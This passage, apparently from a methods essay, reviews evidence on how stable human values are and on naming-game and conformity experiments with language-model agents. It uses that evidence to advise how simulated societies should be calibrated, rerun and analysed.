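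The low drift may be due to the prompts, each of which restated the agent's values and added that values are "deeply ingrained" and take time to change. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026), an experiment on how agents influence one another, suggests that this influence depends only on the text in the current prompt. If so, a designer could make agents revise their values more or less readily by rewriting one sentence. Designers therefore need to calibrate the retention rate against human data rather than treat it as a result of the simulation.

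### How stable people's values are

Panel studies, which ask the same people the same questions over several years, provide these data. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. People often change their answers, so the difficulty is to separate lasting changes from noise. Kiley and Vaisey predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

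predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how consistently people answer. If people's answers only fluctuate around settled views, the first answer is as informative as the second, and φ is 0.5. If changes last, the second answer is more informative, and φ rises towards 1. Most estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 measures showed no evidence of lasting change.

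For example, 2,259 people said in all three interviews whether they thought abortion should be legal after rape. Of these, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been noise, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have repeated their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. The true number is probably about twice that. If x people really changed and half of the others repeated their new answer by chance, then x + (257 − x)/2 = 147, so x is 37, or 1.6% of the sample. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, most measures showed lasting change in less than 1% of people and none in more than 5%, so the same correction would leave most below 2%.

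The same two sociologists reached a similar conclusion with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021). They found that settled views explained the answers better in 71% of cases, lasting change explained them better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

Four years may be too short to see much change. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used longer panels and concluded that adults keep changing. But Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the average change Lersch found was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. In their analysis of 609 questions from five countries, change within people during the panel typically accounted for about 9% of the systematic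 variance in answers, and stable differences between people accounted for the rest. The researchers disagree more about whether to call this "change" than about its size.

Most of those questions concern attitudes and habits rather than basic values such as security or self-direction. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) tracked basic values in 1,599 Dutch people over 12 years in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*. The average correlation between where people ranked on a value, relative to one another, at two different times was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after 12. Most of the instability was already there after a year, which suggests that it was largely noise. If all of the first-year instability was noise, the underlying correlation over 12 years would be about 0.83 (0.44/0.53).

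Younger adults change their values more than older adults do. In the Dutch panel, the correlation between values measured 12 years apart was 0.34 for Millennials and 0.47 for baby boomers. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, analysed two German panels and found that all the values they measured changed up to age 40, though more slowly than in youth. Values should therefore be less stable in a simulated society of students than in one of pensioners.

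So the low drift that Atif and colleagues measured may well be realistic for adults, as they suggest. But people's views also fluctuate a lot in the short term around a settled position. An agent is more rigid than a person if it gives exactly the same answer every time, and too easily changed if it permanently adopts every view it briefly entertains. Researchers could interview agents at three points in a run and estimate φ for them too. A starting profile that doesn't match the persona is harder to defend, because the agent then has the wrong values even if it holds them as firmly as a person would.

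### What changes people's values

According to Leijen and colleagues, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed three sources of value change in adults: physical ageing, life events such as becoming a parent, and events that affect a whole society, such as war or economic crisis. Kiley and Vaisey found more lasting change where something outside the person helps to maintain it. For instance, someone who starts going to church makes friends there, which gives them a reason to keep going. They also found lasting change on all six questions about gay rights, an issue on which American political leaders were publicly changing their positions at the time.

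Most simulated societies model everyday influence between people, which has little detectable effect in these data. Vaisey and Kiley conclude that if local changes, such as new friends, permanently alter people's attitudes, they do so too rarely to detect on most questions. The interviews took place between 2006 and 2014, so they don't show that a persuasive AI system would have as little effect. But if agents frequently change one another's minds in ten-turn chats, the simulation probably exaggerates how much adults influence each other.

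Societies also change without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with different values replace them. Suppose 1.5% of adults die each year, and the young people who replace them are 40 percentage points more likely to approve of some practice. Approval then rises by 0.6 points a year, or 18 points in 30 years. Kiley and Vaisey think that American opinion on marijuana has recently changed mainly in this way, but that many individuals changed their views on gay marriage. A simulated society whose members never age or die leaves this process out, so it may appear to have settled when the real society would keep slowly changing.

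There is less evidence on how agents change their minds, but it suggests that they do so differently from people. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) compared simulated political coalitions, run on the small model Llama3.2-3B, with a standard mathematical model of opinion change rather than with people. On nuclear energy, two coalitions moved towards neutrality in both, but the shift was sharp among the agents and gradual in the mathematical model. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which language models did not weigh conflicting evidence as probability theory requires. People often don't either, so researchers would need to check whether agents make the same errors.

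Researchers can test whether agents revise their values as people do by exposing copies of the same agent to different influences: a relevant argument, a life event, the same claim repeated five times, or its persona description in a new layout. An agent whose values change as much after a new layout as after the birth of a child isn't revising them as a person does.

### Checks before the first rerun

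Researchers should measure the starting distribution of values from what agents express, not from their assigned personas. They can have each agent hold a few conversations, then ask several judges, including people, to rate the transcripts without seeing the personas or knowing the transcripts' order. If the expressed values don't match the survey, researchers can rewrite the personas or select agents whose expressed values do match. This is especially important when mapping basins of attraction, because if most agents express traditional, security-minded values whatever their persona, a researcher could assign 20 very different starting distributions and still run the society 20 times from nearly the same one.

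Researchers should also run a no-interaction control, which Atif and colleagues do not report. The same agents would address the same topics for the same number of rounds, but without seeing what the others say. For example, each agent could write its contributions alone and remember them as usual. Suppose 10% of agents have traditional, survival-oriented personas, and 37% express those values by the end of the normal run. If 34% do so by the end of the control, interaction accounts for only about 3 points of the 27-point increase. A second control, in which agents talk to each other about an irrelevant topic such as the weather, would show whether a longer memory is enough to change the values they express.

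Finally, researchers should state in advance how much drift would be realistic, which requires deciding how much time a run represents. Six conversations could stand for a week or for ten years, and Atif and colleagues rightly don't claim that theirs correspond to any real period. The American panel suggests that over two years, about 1% or 2% of adults make a lasting change in their view on a typical question, and perhaps 5% to 10% do on the most changeable ones. The figure should be higher for people under 30 on some questions, and a run that represents decades should also include generational turnover. The agents are too easily influenced if a fifth of the adults permanently change their view of abortion in two simulated years, but if nobody ever changes, the society will end each run where it began.

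This limit should apply only to runs without an AI adviser, since the available panels mostly describe people who had never talked to a chatbot. If researchers also tuned the agents to stay within it when an adviser is present, they would be assuming that AI systems hardly change people's values, which the reruns are partly meant to test.

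## Let the agents interact and see whether they form conventions

Once the agents express roughly the right values and hold them about as firmly as people do, the researcher can let them influence one another. It makes sense to start with something simpler than values, because if agents come to agree on a moral question, it is hard to tell whether they influenced one another or the model already tended to give that answer. In the naming game, the agents only have to agree on a meaningless name, and no name is better than any other, so the two explanations are easier to separate. The best-known version with language models is by Ashery and colleagues.

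### The naming game

Luc Steels introduced the game in 1995 to study how a vocabulary can arise without anyone designing it. In the standard simple version, each agent keeps a list of names for an object. Two agents meet at random, and one says a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the other agent already knows the name, both delete every other name. Otherwise, the other agent adds the name to its list. No agent sees the whole group or tries to make it agree, but simulated groups still end up sharing one name.

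In the language-model version, the software picks two agents at random and shows each a list of letters. Each agent chooses one without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. An agent's prompt contains the rules and a record of its last five interactions, with its own choices, its partners' choices and the points. The software shuffles the list every time, so agents can't agree by always picking the first letter.

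The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and asks which letter Player 1 should pick. It doesn't mention a group, so an agent has no reason to think that its partner changes from one interaction to the next. This makes agreement harder to reach across the group than within a pair. If two agents have matched on F and two others on J, all four have a good reason to keep their letter, but when an F agent meets a J agent, one of them has to switch letters for the two to match.

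### Agreement in groups of 24

Ashery and colleagues mostly used groups of 24 agents choosing from 10 letters. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, all of which are now old. They report the winning letters from 40 runs each with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 27 with Claude and 20 with Llama 2. Groups using each model formed conventions, meaning shared patterns of behaviour to which there were alternatives that would have worked equally well.

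The groups had a shared letter by population round 15 with every model except Llama 2, which was slower. In the follow-up paper, a population round has as many pairings as the group has agents. If the same definition applies here, 15 rounds are 360 pairings, or about 30 interactions per agent. With Llama 3, groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, in a similar number of rounds, and so did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

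The groups with 26 letters always settled on A, which Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly picked even before their first interaction, so they hardly needed to negotiate. The main experiments left A out, but some of the 10 letters still won much more often than others, and the favoured letters differed between models. This happened even with Llama 2 and Claude, whose agents showed no detectable preference among the 10 letters in their first choice. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, a group's tendency to settle on one option more often than its members' initial choices would predict.

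### How two equal names become unequal

The effect is easiest to follow when the agents choose between only two letters, Q and M. The table shows how often agents with no memory chose M, how many of 40 runs ended with everyone using M, and how many agents it later took to overturn each convention.

| Model | M on first choice | Runs won by M | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
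|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

None of the first-choice percentages differs significantly from 50%, but M won every run with two of the models. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens with Llama 3.1. An agent first chooses M with probability 0.508. If its first interaction is a match, it nearly always repeats its letter in the second, and if it is a mismatch, it nearly always switches to its partner's. Across the four possible first interactions, the probability of choosing M next is 0.951, 0.005, 0.003 or 0.990. The average is 0.487, which if anything leans slightly towards Q.

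The preference for M appears at the third choice. By then an agent usually has one of eight memories, which come in pairs that are identical except that Q and M are swapped. An agent that treated the letters alike would respond to both memories in a pair in the same way, but with the letters swapped.

| The agent's last two interactions | Chooses M next | Same history with Q and M swapped: chooses Q next |
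|---|---|---|
| Played M and met Q, then played Q and met M | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Matched on Q, then played Q and met M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Played Q and met M, then matched on M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The average probability of M over all eight memories is 0.563. More than three-quarters of the lean towards M comes from the first row, which describes agents that have failed twice in a row. If they have just played Q, they usually move to M, but if they have just played M, they are more likely to stay with it.

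A lean of six percentage points can decide 40 runs out of 40 because it affects what happens after every mismatch. In a mismatch, one agent played Q and the other played M. If both switched, the group would have as many M players as before. But when both agents have failed twice, the one that just played Q chooses M next with probability 0.848, and the one that just played M chooses it again with probability 0.549. Together they make 1.40 choices of M on average, up from one.

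The other combinations of histories also add choices of M, though one adds almost none. The average over all four is about 1.25, so M gains roughly one extra player for every four mismatches. In a group that starts with 12 players of each letter, 48 mismatches at this rate would convert the 12 who play Q. This is only a rough illustration, because the real rate changes as agents fill their memories with five interactions. But it shows why a small bias can outweigh luck, which helps Q about as often as M and tends to cancel out.

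The "collective bias" is also present in individual agents, which treat Q and M differently, but a researcher who tests them only with empty memories won't see it. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, a follow-up from the same research group, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extracted the model's choice probabilities for every possible memory, of which there are 1,365 with two words and five remembered interactions. They then simulated whole groups from these stored probabilities without consulting the model again, and the results closely matched those of groups that did consult it. So the group's bias follows from how a single agent responds to all its possible histories, although it would be hard to guess without running the simulation.

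It is unclear why Llama 3.1 responds this way. The response doesn't seem to depend on the tuning that turned the model into a chatbot. When Ashery and colleagues had the untuned version choose between two random strings, it had no preference at first, but on its second choice it picked one of them 63% of the time.

Collective bias isn't universal, either. Claude's 26 wins out of 40 are weak evidence of it, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. With Llama 3, X always beat Y and Alice always beat Bob, but F beat J in only 24 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 27% of the time.

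### Words with social meaning, and larger groups

Flint and colleagues also replaced letters with pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman". They tested 11 pairs on four models and simulated 1,000 runs of 24 agents for each pair and model. Interaction sometimes amplified a preference agents already had, sometimes created one where there had been none, and sometimes reversed one. Agents built on Llama 3.1 initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", the agents' first choices were nearly identical across the models, but groups built on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups built on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

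Larger groups had more predictable outcomes. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in about 63% of runs in the smallest groups shown, and in every run in the largest. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For a few combinations of model and words, agents often failed to agree, as when large groups of Llama agents chose between "old" and "young".

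Group size strongly affects what reruns show. In a small group, luck can decide which word wins, so the reruns will differ and the researcher will notice that the outcome is arbitrary. In a large group, even a slight asymmetry in how the model reacts to two words can make the same word win every time. If 1,000 reruns from empty memories all end with the same word, the researcher may have learned only which word the model reacts to more readily. Adding agents makes the simulation look more like a real society, but it can hide how arbitrary the outcome is.

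### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues then tested how hard it is to overturn a convention. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only successful matches on the same letter. They added a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter, and looked for the critical mass, the smallest minority that converts everyone else. Smaller minorities left the group in a mixed state.

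The critical mass of committed agents ranged from 2% of the group, to overturn Q with Llama 3, to 67%, to overturn M with Llama 2. With Llama 3.1, a group that had agreed on Q switched to M without any committed agents. The letter that groups usually settled on when starting from scratch was also harder to overturn, except with Claude, where overturning either letter took 5 committed agents out of 24, which fits Claude's weak collective bias.

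The range partly reflects differences between the experiments. The Llama 3 groups had 48 agents that remembered three interactions rather than five, and each condition was run only 3 times rather than 10. But the other three models were all tested with the same setup, and their critical masses for M still ranged from 21% to 67%. Experiments with people support a threshold of around 25%, so a researcher who had tested only Claude might have concluded that language-model agents resemble people in this respect. Anyone simulating how many activists it takes to change a moral norm would get very different answers depending on the model.

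Ashery and colleagues did not intend their agents to stand in for people. They add that if collective bias turns out to be specific to language models, simulations of human societies will need extra care.

### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the results may be less interesting than they seem. They first object to a line in the simulation code that, after a success, deletes every name except the matched one from an agent's inventory. This makes later matches on that name more likely, so they consider it trivial that agents go on to choose it.

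Their other objection is data leakage, which occurs when a model draws on published results from its training data in a test meant to produce those results afresh. The models have presumably been trained on the large scientific literature about the naming game and its relatives. To check whether models recognize the game, Barrie and Törnberg gave its rules to 14 models, 10 times each. They asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognized a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They did less well at predicting that everyone would end up with the same choice, but many predicted it.

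On this view, agents that form a convention and agents that act out what they have read about conventions would look the same from outside. Replacing the letters with unusual symbols wouldn't help much, because the structure of the game would still be recognizable. Barrie and Törnberg suggest that a completely new game would be a better test, but admit it is hard to invent one that is also relevant to human behaviour.

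In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the pruning rule as a standard part of the game. They say the puzzle is how pairs that have agreed on different names ever reach a common one. Pruning may make this harder by entrenching the differences. It also treats all names alike, so it can't explain why M beats Q.

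Later experiments answer the first objection better, because their agents reached agreement without pruning. In the model Flint and colleagues describe, an agent with a full memory drops only its oldest interaction, and almost all the groups still agreed.

The reply to the data leakage objection has several parts, which vary in strength:

- **There is no right name to remember.** The literature may tell a model that groups agree, but not that they should agree on M. This rules out the simplest form of leakage, though a model could still have learned how to play.

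- **The models think they are playing against one partner.** In the example answer that Barrie and Törnberg quote, the model predicts that both players will "lock in" to their first success. Ashery and colleagues asked the models directly, five times each, whether they faced one player or a population, and every answer was one player. So the agents apparently don't know that they are in the kind of group experiment whose outcome they are supposed to be reproducing.

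- **Following the models' own advice wouldn't produce agreement.** If all pairs locked in to their first success, the group would remain divided. This holds even if agents switch to their partner's name after every failure, since they would then just trade names. Agreement requires agents to weigh several past interactions, as Llama 3.1 does.

- **Committed minorities can change the outcome.** If the agents were following a script that ended in a particular convention, a minority shouldn't be able to overturn it. But an agent that had learned from its training data to adapt to its partner's recent choices would also give way, so this shows only that agents respond to their memories.

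- **Llama 3.1 abandons Q spontaneously.** This is hard to explain as the use of textbook knowledge, because the model is giving up a choice that has earned it points every time. It is also hard to see as human-like. If every driver in a country keeps left, they don't drift to the right without a reason.

Ashery and colleagues add that a model can recognize a game and still take the prompt literally, though they grant that this is difficult to test conclusively. They also say that language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma behave neither like typical people nor like players who know the theory. In some informal tests of another game, where one player proposes how to divide money and the other may refuse, they report that most models claimed to base their choices on the existing literature. Leakage could therefore be a much bigger problem in simulations of fairness than in a game about arbitrary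 letters.

### SILICA and the order of the names

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) introduces SILICA, a benchmark that includes a naming game with 24 agents, 10 names and a memory of five interactions. The game ends when the paired agents choose the same name in 95% of the last 50 interactions, or after 3,000 interactions. Of 12 openly available models, 10 usually formed conventions.

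Six of these models met the criterion after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which it can be met. In the five cases with a detailed record, the agents matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list, so they were not negotiating. In this version, every agent saw the names in the same order, and the software counted an unreadable answer as a vote for the first name. The agents might therefore have agreed instantly because they shared a habit of picking whatever comes first.

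Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own random ordering of the same names, and had the software replace unreadable answers with a random name. Of the eight models tested this way, seven still reached agreement in every run, but mostly took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The five models with detailed records now needed 75 to 129 interactions. The eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. (The paper is inconsistent about whether one of the seven, R1-Distill, slowed down at all.)

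In most cases the same name won as before, although it was no longer first in every agent's list. So the models seem to share a preference for the name itself, much as Llama 3 prefers the letter A. The agents now had to negotiate some, but they still needed far fewer interactions than the simple rule-based agents, which took a median of 2,076. A preference shared by all the agents from the start would explain much of that difference.

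Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the start, so the effect of shuffling doesn't undermine the original experiments. Bin Tareaf first concluded that agents formed conventions by retrieving them rather than negotiating, and dropped this conclusion only after reading the transcripts and adding the control. A simulation about values could easily contain a similar cue, such as listing the traditional answer first for every agent. All the agents might then agree on the traditional answer immediately in every run.

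Other details that should be irrelevant also mattered. Putting the persona in a table instead of a sentence reduced the share of Phi-3 runs that formed a convention from 90% to zero. With a self-interested persona, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 went from never forming conventions to always forming them. The critical mass was 20% of the group for two models and between 30% and 40% for five others, while two models kept their convention against every minority tested, up to 40%.

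One SILICA variant reverses the payoffs, rewarding agents for choosing different names. Bin Tareaf reports that this did not reverse the finding about conventions, and counts that as a sign of robustness. But if the agents kept agreeing when they were rewarded for disagreeing, the result looks more like evidence for Barrie and Törnberg's view, or for a tendency to copy that has little to do with the game. The benchmark's models are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger ones may respond better to the payoffs.

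### What the experiments settle

Two more recent studies help to separate the preferences agents start with from the effects of their interaction. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents in fixed networks where each could interact with only three neighbours. The model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, the payoffs were again +100 and −50, and agents saw 10 letters in shuffled order. In 2,000 trials without memory, the model showed no significant preference among the letters. The researchers then ran the game 432 times, with eight networks and memories of 2, 5 or 10 interactions.

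Centralized networks, in which some parts of the group are tightly clustered and far from the others, consistently kept more competing conventions than decentralized ones. A longer memory made centralized networks settle faster, but on several conventions instead of one. The prompts don't describe the network, so an agent couldn't know which kind it was in. If the agents were acting out a remembered story in which everyone agrees, it is hard to see why the outcome would depend on connections they knew nothing about. This seems to me better evidence against a scripted outcome than most of the points in the reply.

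Agreement doesn't require rewards, either. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) told agents only that players repeatedly choose a label for the same thing. The prompt mentioned no payoff or goal of agreeing. In each interaction, one agent says a meaningless five-letter label, and the other adds it to a memory of the last 20 labels it has heard. Groups still came to share a label, including groups built on much newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5. A model might still associate the words "players" and "same referent" with the naming game, but its choices can't be a response to an offered payoff.

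Their explanation is that models amplify the majority in their memory. If 12 of the 20 labels an agent remembers are the same, and it uses that label more than 60% of the time, the label tends to become more common in other agents' memories. Those agents then tend to use it even more, until no other label is left. An agent that used each label in proportion to how often it appeared in its memory would not amplify the majority. Minegishi and colleagues conjecture that the amplification comes from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

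This tendency was stronger in larger models, which also had more influence. When equal numbers of larger and smaller models from the same family started with different labels, the larger model's label won between 67% and 83% of the time, depending on the family. Results were more even among three models of similar size from different families, whose labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time. If a simulation of AI influence uses a larger model for the AI adviser than for the people, the adviser may therefore be persuasive simply because of its model's size, whatever it says.

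I think Barrie and Törnberg are probably right that training shapes how each agent plays, and Ashery and colleagues are right that this doesn't mean the group is just repeating a convention from its training. The agents have to interact to agree, and who meets whom affects whether they do. But the model often determines which convention they choose, through a preference for a certain name or a slight asymmetry in how agents react to past interactions. The model's influence on the choice matters more for a test of value equilibria, because such a test should show what values a society would settle on, and not just that it would settle.

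Agents that amplify whatever they hear most often will agree even on a random string of letters. They might agree on a moral principle for the same reason, and then produce good arguments for it if asked.

### From names to values

Ashery and colleagues define a convention as the outcome everyone expects when two or more equivalent actions are available. Moral views are rarely equivalent. An inheritance tax costs some families money whatever their neighbours think of it. Someone who refuses to eat meat because animals suffer still has that reason when most other people eat meat. A norm of giving away a tenth of one's income costs more to follow than a norm of giving nothing, even if everyone agrees on it.

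These differences can change what kind of equilibrium is possible. In the naming game, if a share p of an agent's partners play M, the agent earns an average of 150p − 50 points by playing M and 100 − 150p by playing Q. Agents therefore do better by following the majority, and a group in which anyone can meet anyone tends towards unanimity. The result changes if half the agents get a private benefit of 200 points whenever they play Q, and the other half get the same benefit for playing M. Even if everyone else plays M, an agent that benefits from Q earns 150 points by playing Q (200 − 50) and only 100 by playing M. Neither half has a reason to switch, so the group stays divided however long it plays, although a researcher who assumed that values work like names would have expected agreement.

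Even when the words are socially loaded, the agents are agreeing on which word to say to score points. A group that settles on "gay" rather than "straight" hasn't expressed a view about gay people, and nobody in the simulation is better or worse off because of the choice. The agents also exchange only single words, so they can't give each other reasons.

Some moral practices resemble conventions. Many men who fought duels may have disapproved of duelling, but a gentleman who refused a challenge while others still accepted them could lose his reputation. Experiments on committed minorities may help us understand how a norm could collapse when people follow it mainly because others do. They are much less informative about norms that people hold for independent reasons.

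A naming game for values would need options that affect agents differently, and agents that can argue about those options. The researcher could then keep the wording the same but swap the consequences, so that the agents that gained from a norm now lose from it. If the group still settles on the same norm, the agents' interests did not determine the outcome.

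## Rerun the society and map where it settles

Once the agents can influence one another, a researcher can rerun the society many times to find its attractors and the basin of each. For very simple societies, the researcher can use less compute by measuring how a single agent responds to each possible state of the group, then calculating where a group of such agents would settle.

### What to change between runs

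The starting share of each view is the most important thing to vary. A researcher studying attitudes to euthanasia could start the society with 10% of agents in favour, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. Runs that differ only in their random seed can easily miss an attractor that the society reaches only from other starting points. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes 30 such runs of a simulated technology forum, and treats the variation between them as something to describe rather than average away.

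Luck matters most near the boundary between two basins. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) had 20 agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly choose among 16 positions. The position at one end paid a bonus, the payoffs elsewhere rose to a peak at a different position, and agents earned a little extra for sitting with their neighbours. Qian tried nine combinations of payoffs, with eight seeds each. In the three combinations where the bonus was larger than the peak, every agent sat at the bonus position in every measured round of every run. But when the bonus was 6 and the peak 8.4, seven runs ended at or near the peak and one ended at the bonus position.

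The agents could see the payoffs, so it isn't surprising that they usually crowded where payoffs were high. The stray run is more informative because only chance separated it from the other seven. An outcome with a one-in-eight chance would fail to appear in eight runs about a third of the time (0.875⁸ = 34%), so some of the other combinations may have had a second endpoint that never appeared. It therefore makes sense to begin with one or two runs from each of many starting points, then add seeds wherever neighbouring starting points lead to different endpoints.

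Who meets whom should vary too. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) compares three types of starting network among 50 agents. The average number of connections is nearly the same in all three (3.84, 3.84 and 4.00), so any difference in outcome comes from the pattern of connections. The study covers every combination of its settings, 540 runs in all, and counts each run as one observation. Counting each agent instead would exaggerate the evidence, because agents in the same run influence one another and so are not independent.

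If a result is about the society, it should not depend on the wording of the prompt or the choice of model, and researchers can test this by changing them. *SocioVerse2* (2026) keeps the population and its environment fixed and changes only what makes the decisions, comparing a classical hand-written rule with three language models. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt the naming game of Ashery and colleagues with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the original prompt, the model is an outside observer asked what a player should choose. When they addressed the model as the player instead, the share of runs that settled on the letter M rose from 35% to 100%.

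### When a run has settled

In their study of group size, Flint and colleagues stopped a run once at least 98% of the last 3N interactions were matches, where N is the number of agents. Each agent takes part in about six of those interactions, enough to replace all five interactions in its memory. Runs that never met this threshold ended after 1,000 population rounds.

A rule like this suits conventions but not values, because a society that had permanently divided 70:30 over a moral question would never meet it. A better rule for values is to wait until the distribution of views stops changing by more than chance would explain, then continue a few of the runs for perhaps ten times as long to check whether it changes again. In the network experiments by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, the median run was down to three or fewer conventions after about 200 rounds, but only a minority of runs had reached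 a single one. Stopping at that point would not have shown whether the remaining conventions were permanent.

Some societies never settle. When Flint and colleagues had large groups of Llama 3.1 agents choose between "less" and "more", neither word was stable once the group had adopted it, so usage kept shifting. If the experiment stopped after a fixed number of rounds, this would look like slow agreement.

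Researchers also need to report the endpoint of each run, not only the average. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 people who copy the AI assistants and instructions that have worked well for others. It runs each setting 100 times for 2,000 generations and combines the last 100 generations of all the runs. This gives a good picture of which assistants do well overall. But if 50 runs ended with everybody cooperating and 50 with nobody cooperating, the average would be 50% cooperation, which no run reached.

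### How many runs

A researcher needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an attractor that the society reaches from 5% of starts. With only 40 runs, the researcher would miss it about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). An attractor that the society reaches from 1% of starts takes 299 runs. In general, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the share of starts that lead to the attractor. This share depends on how the researcher draws the starts. The society may reach an attractor from 5% of starts if they are spread evenly over all possible opinions, but if they all resemble the real population today, it may never reach that attractor or may almost always reach it.

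Measuring a basin's size takes more runs than finding the basin. Downes and colleagues ran each of their eight versions of the naming game 20 times. In the baseline version, M won 7 of the 20 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 57%. The intervals for all seven versions with the observer's wording included 50%, so none of their results could be distinguished from chance. A researcher would need about 85 runs for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 35% from 50%, and about 375 runs of each version to distinguish 35% from 45%. Twenty runs per version are enough to detect only effects as large as that of addressing the model as the player.

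Few published simulations report close to this many runs. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 simulations, and in 37% of those they could score, a reader could not tell how many times the researchers ran the simulation. Only one person did the scoring, so this figure is approximate.

Runs are scarce partly because of their cost. Qian's whole project, including a second experiment on betting, cost $139 for about 43,000 calls to the model, or a third of a cent per call. The total was low because Qian used few agents and a short task. In a society of 1,000 agents who each act in 100 rounds, a single run takes 100,000 calls and would cost about $320 at the same price. The 59 runs would cost $19,000, and repeating them for every combination of three models, three networks and three prompts would cost about half a million dollars. Agents with long memories would cost more because their prompts are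 longer.

### Calculating the endpoints from one agent's responses

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues show how much a researcher can learn without simulating the whole group. They used nine models, including Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with any step-by-step reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum. They wrote 100 pairs of opposed opinions, mostly political, such as "rehabilitative justice" and "punitive justice", plus a few trivial ones, such as "cats" and "dogs".

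Each group had 50 agents. At every step, the software picked one agent at random and showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' opinions. It then asked which opinion the agent wanted to support. The agents had no personas, memories or payoffs, and they did not see their own previous opinions.

Let m be the number of agents who support opinion A minus the number who support B, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose A at different values of m. For nearly all models and pairs, the answer fitted the same S-shaped curve:

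P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. The majority force β measures how sharply agents follow the majority, and at β = 0 they choose at random. The bias h measures how far the model leans towards A. If h is 0.1, for example, A needs only 45% support (m = −0.1) for agents to choose it half the time.

The group is in equilibrium when the opinions that agents choose, on average, match the opinions they see. This gives the equation

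m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Suppose β is 1.5 and h is 0. If 60% of agents support A, m is 0.2. Agents who see this will choose A often enough to raise m to tanh(0.3) = 0.29, which then raises it to 0.41, 0.55 and 0.68, until it levels off at about 0.86. At that point 93% of the group supports A. Starting from 40% support, the same steps lead to −0.86, where 93% support B. An even split also solves the equation, but any small departure from it grows. A bias changes both the stable states and the boundary between them:

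| Bias h (with β = 1.5) | Support for A if B wins | Starting support above which A wins | Support for A if A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 50% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 42% | 94% |
| 0.10 | 12% | 34% | 95% |
| 0.20 | B cannot last | any | 97% |

The state in which B wins disappears when h exceeds about 0.14. Below that limit, the society can settle on B, the view its members lean against, if enough of them start with it. If β is 1 or less, there is only one stable state, whatever the bias.

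This method needs few model calls. An agent in a group of 50 can see only 50 different splits among the other 49, so asking about each split 100 times takes 5,000 calls. A single run in which every agent reconsiders its opinion 100 times takes the same number.

### What the conformity experiments found

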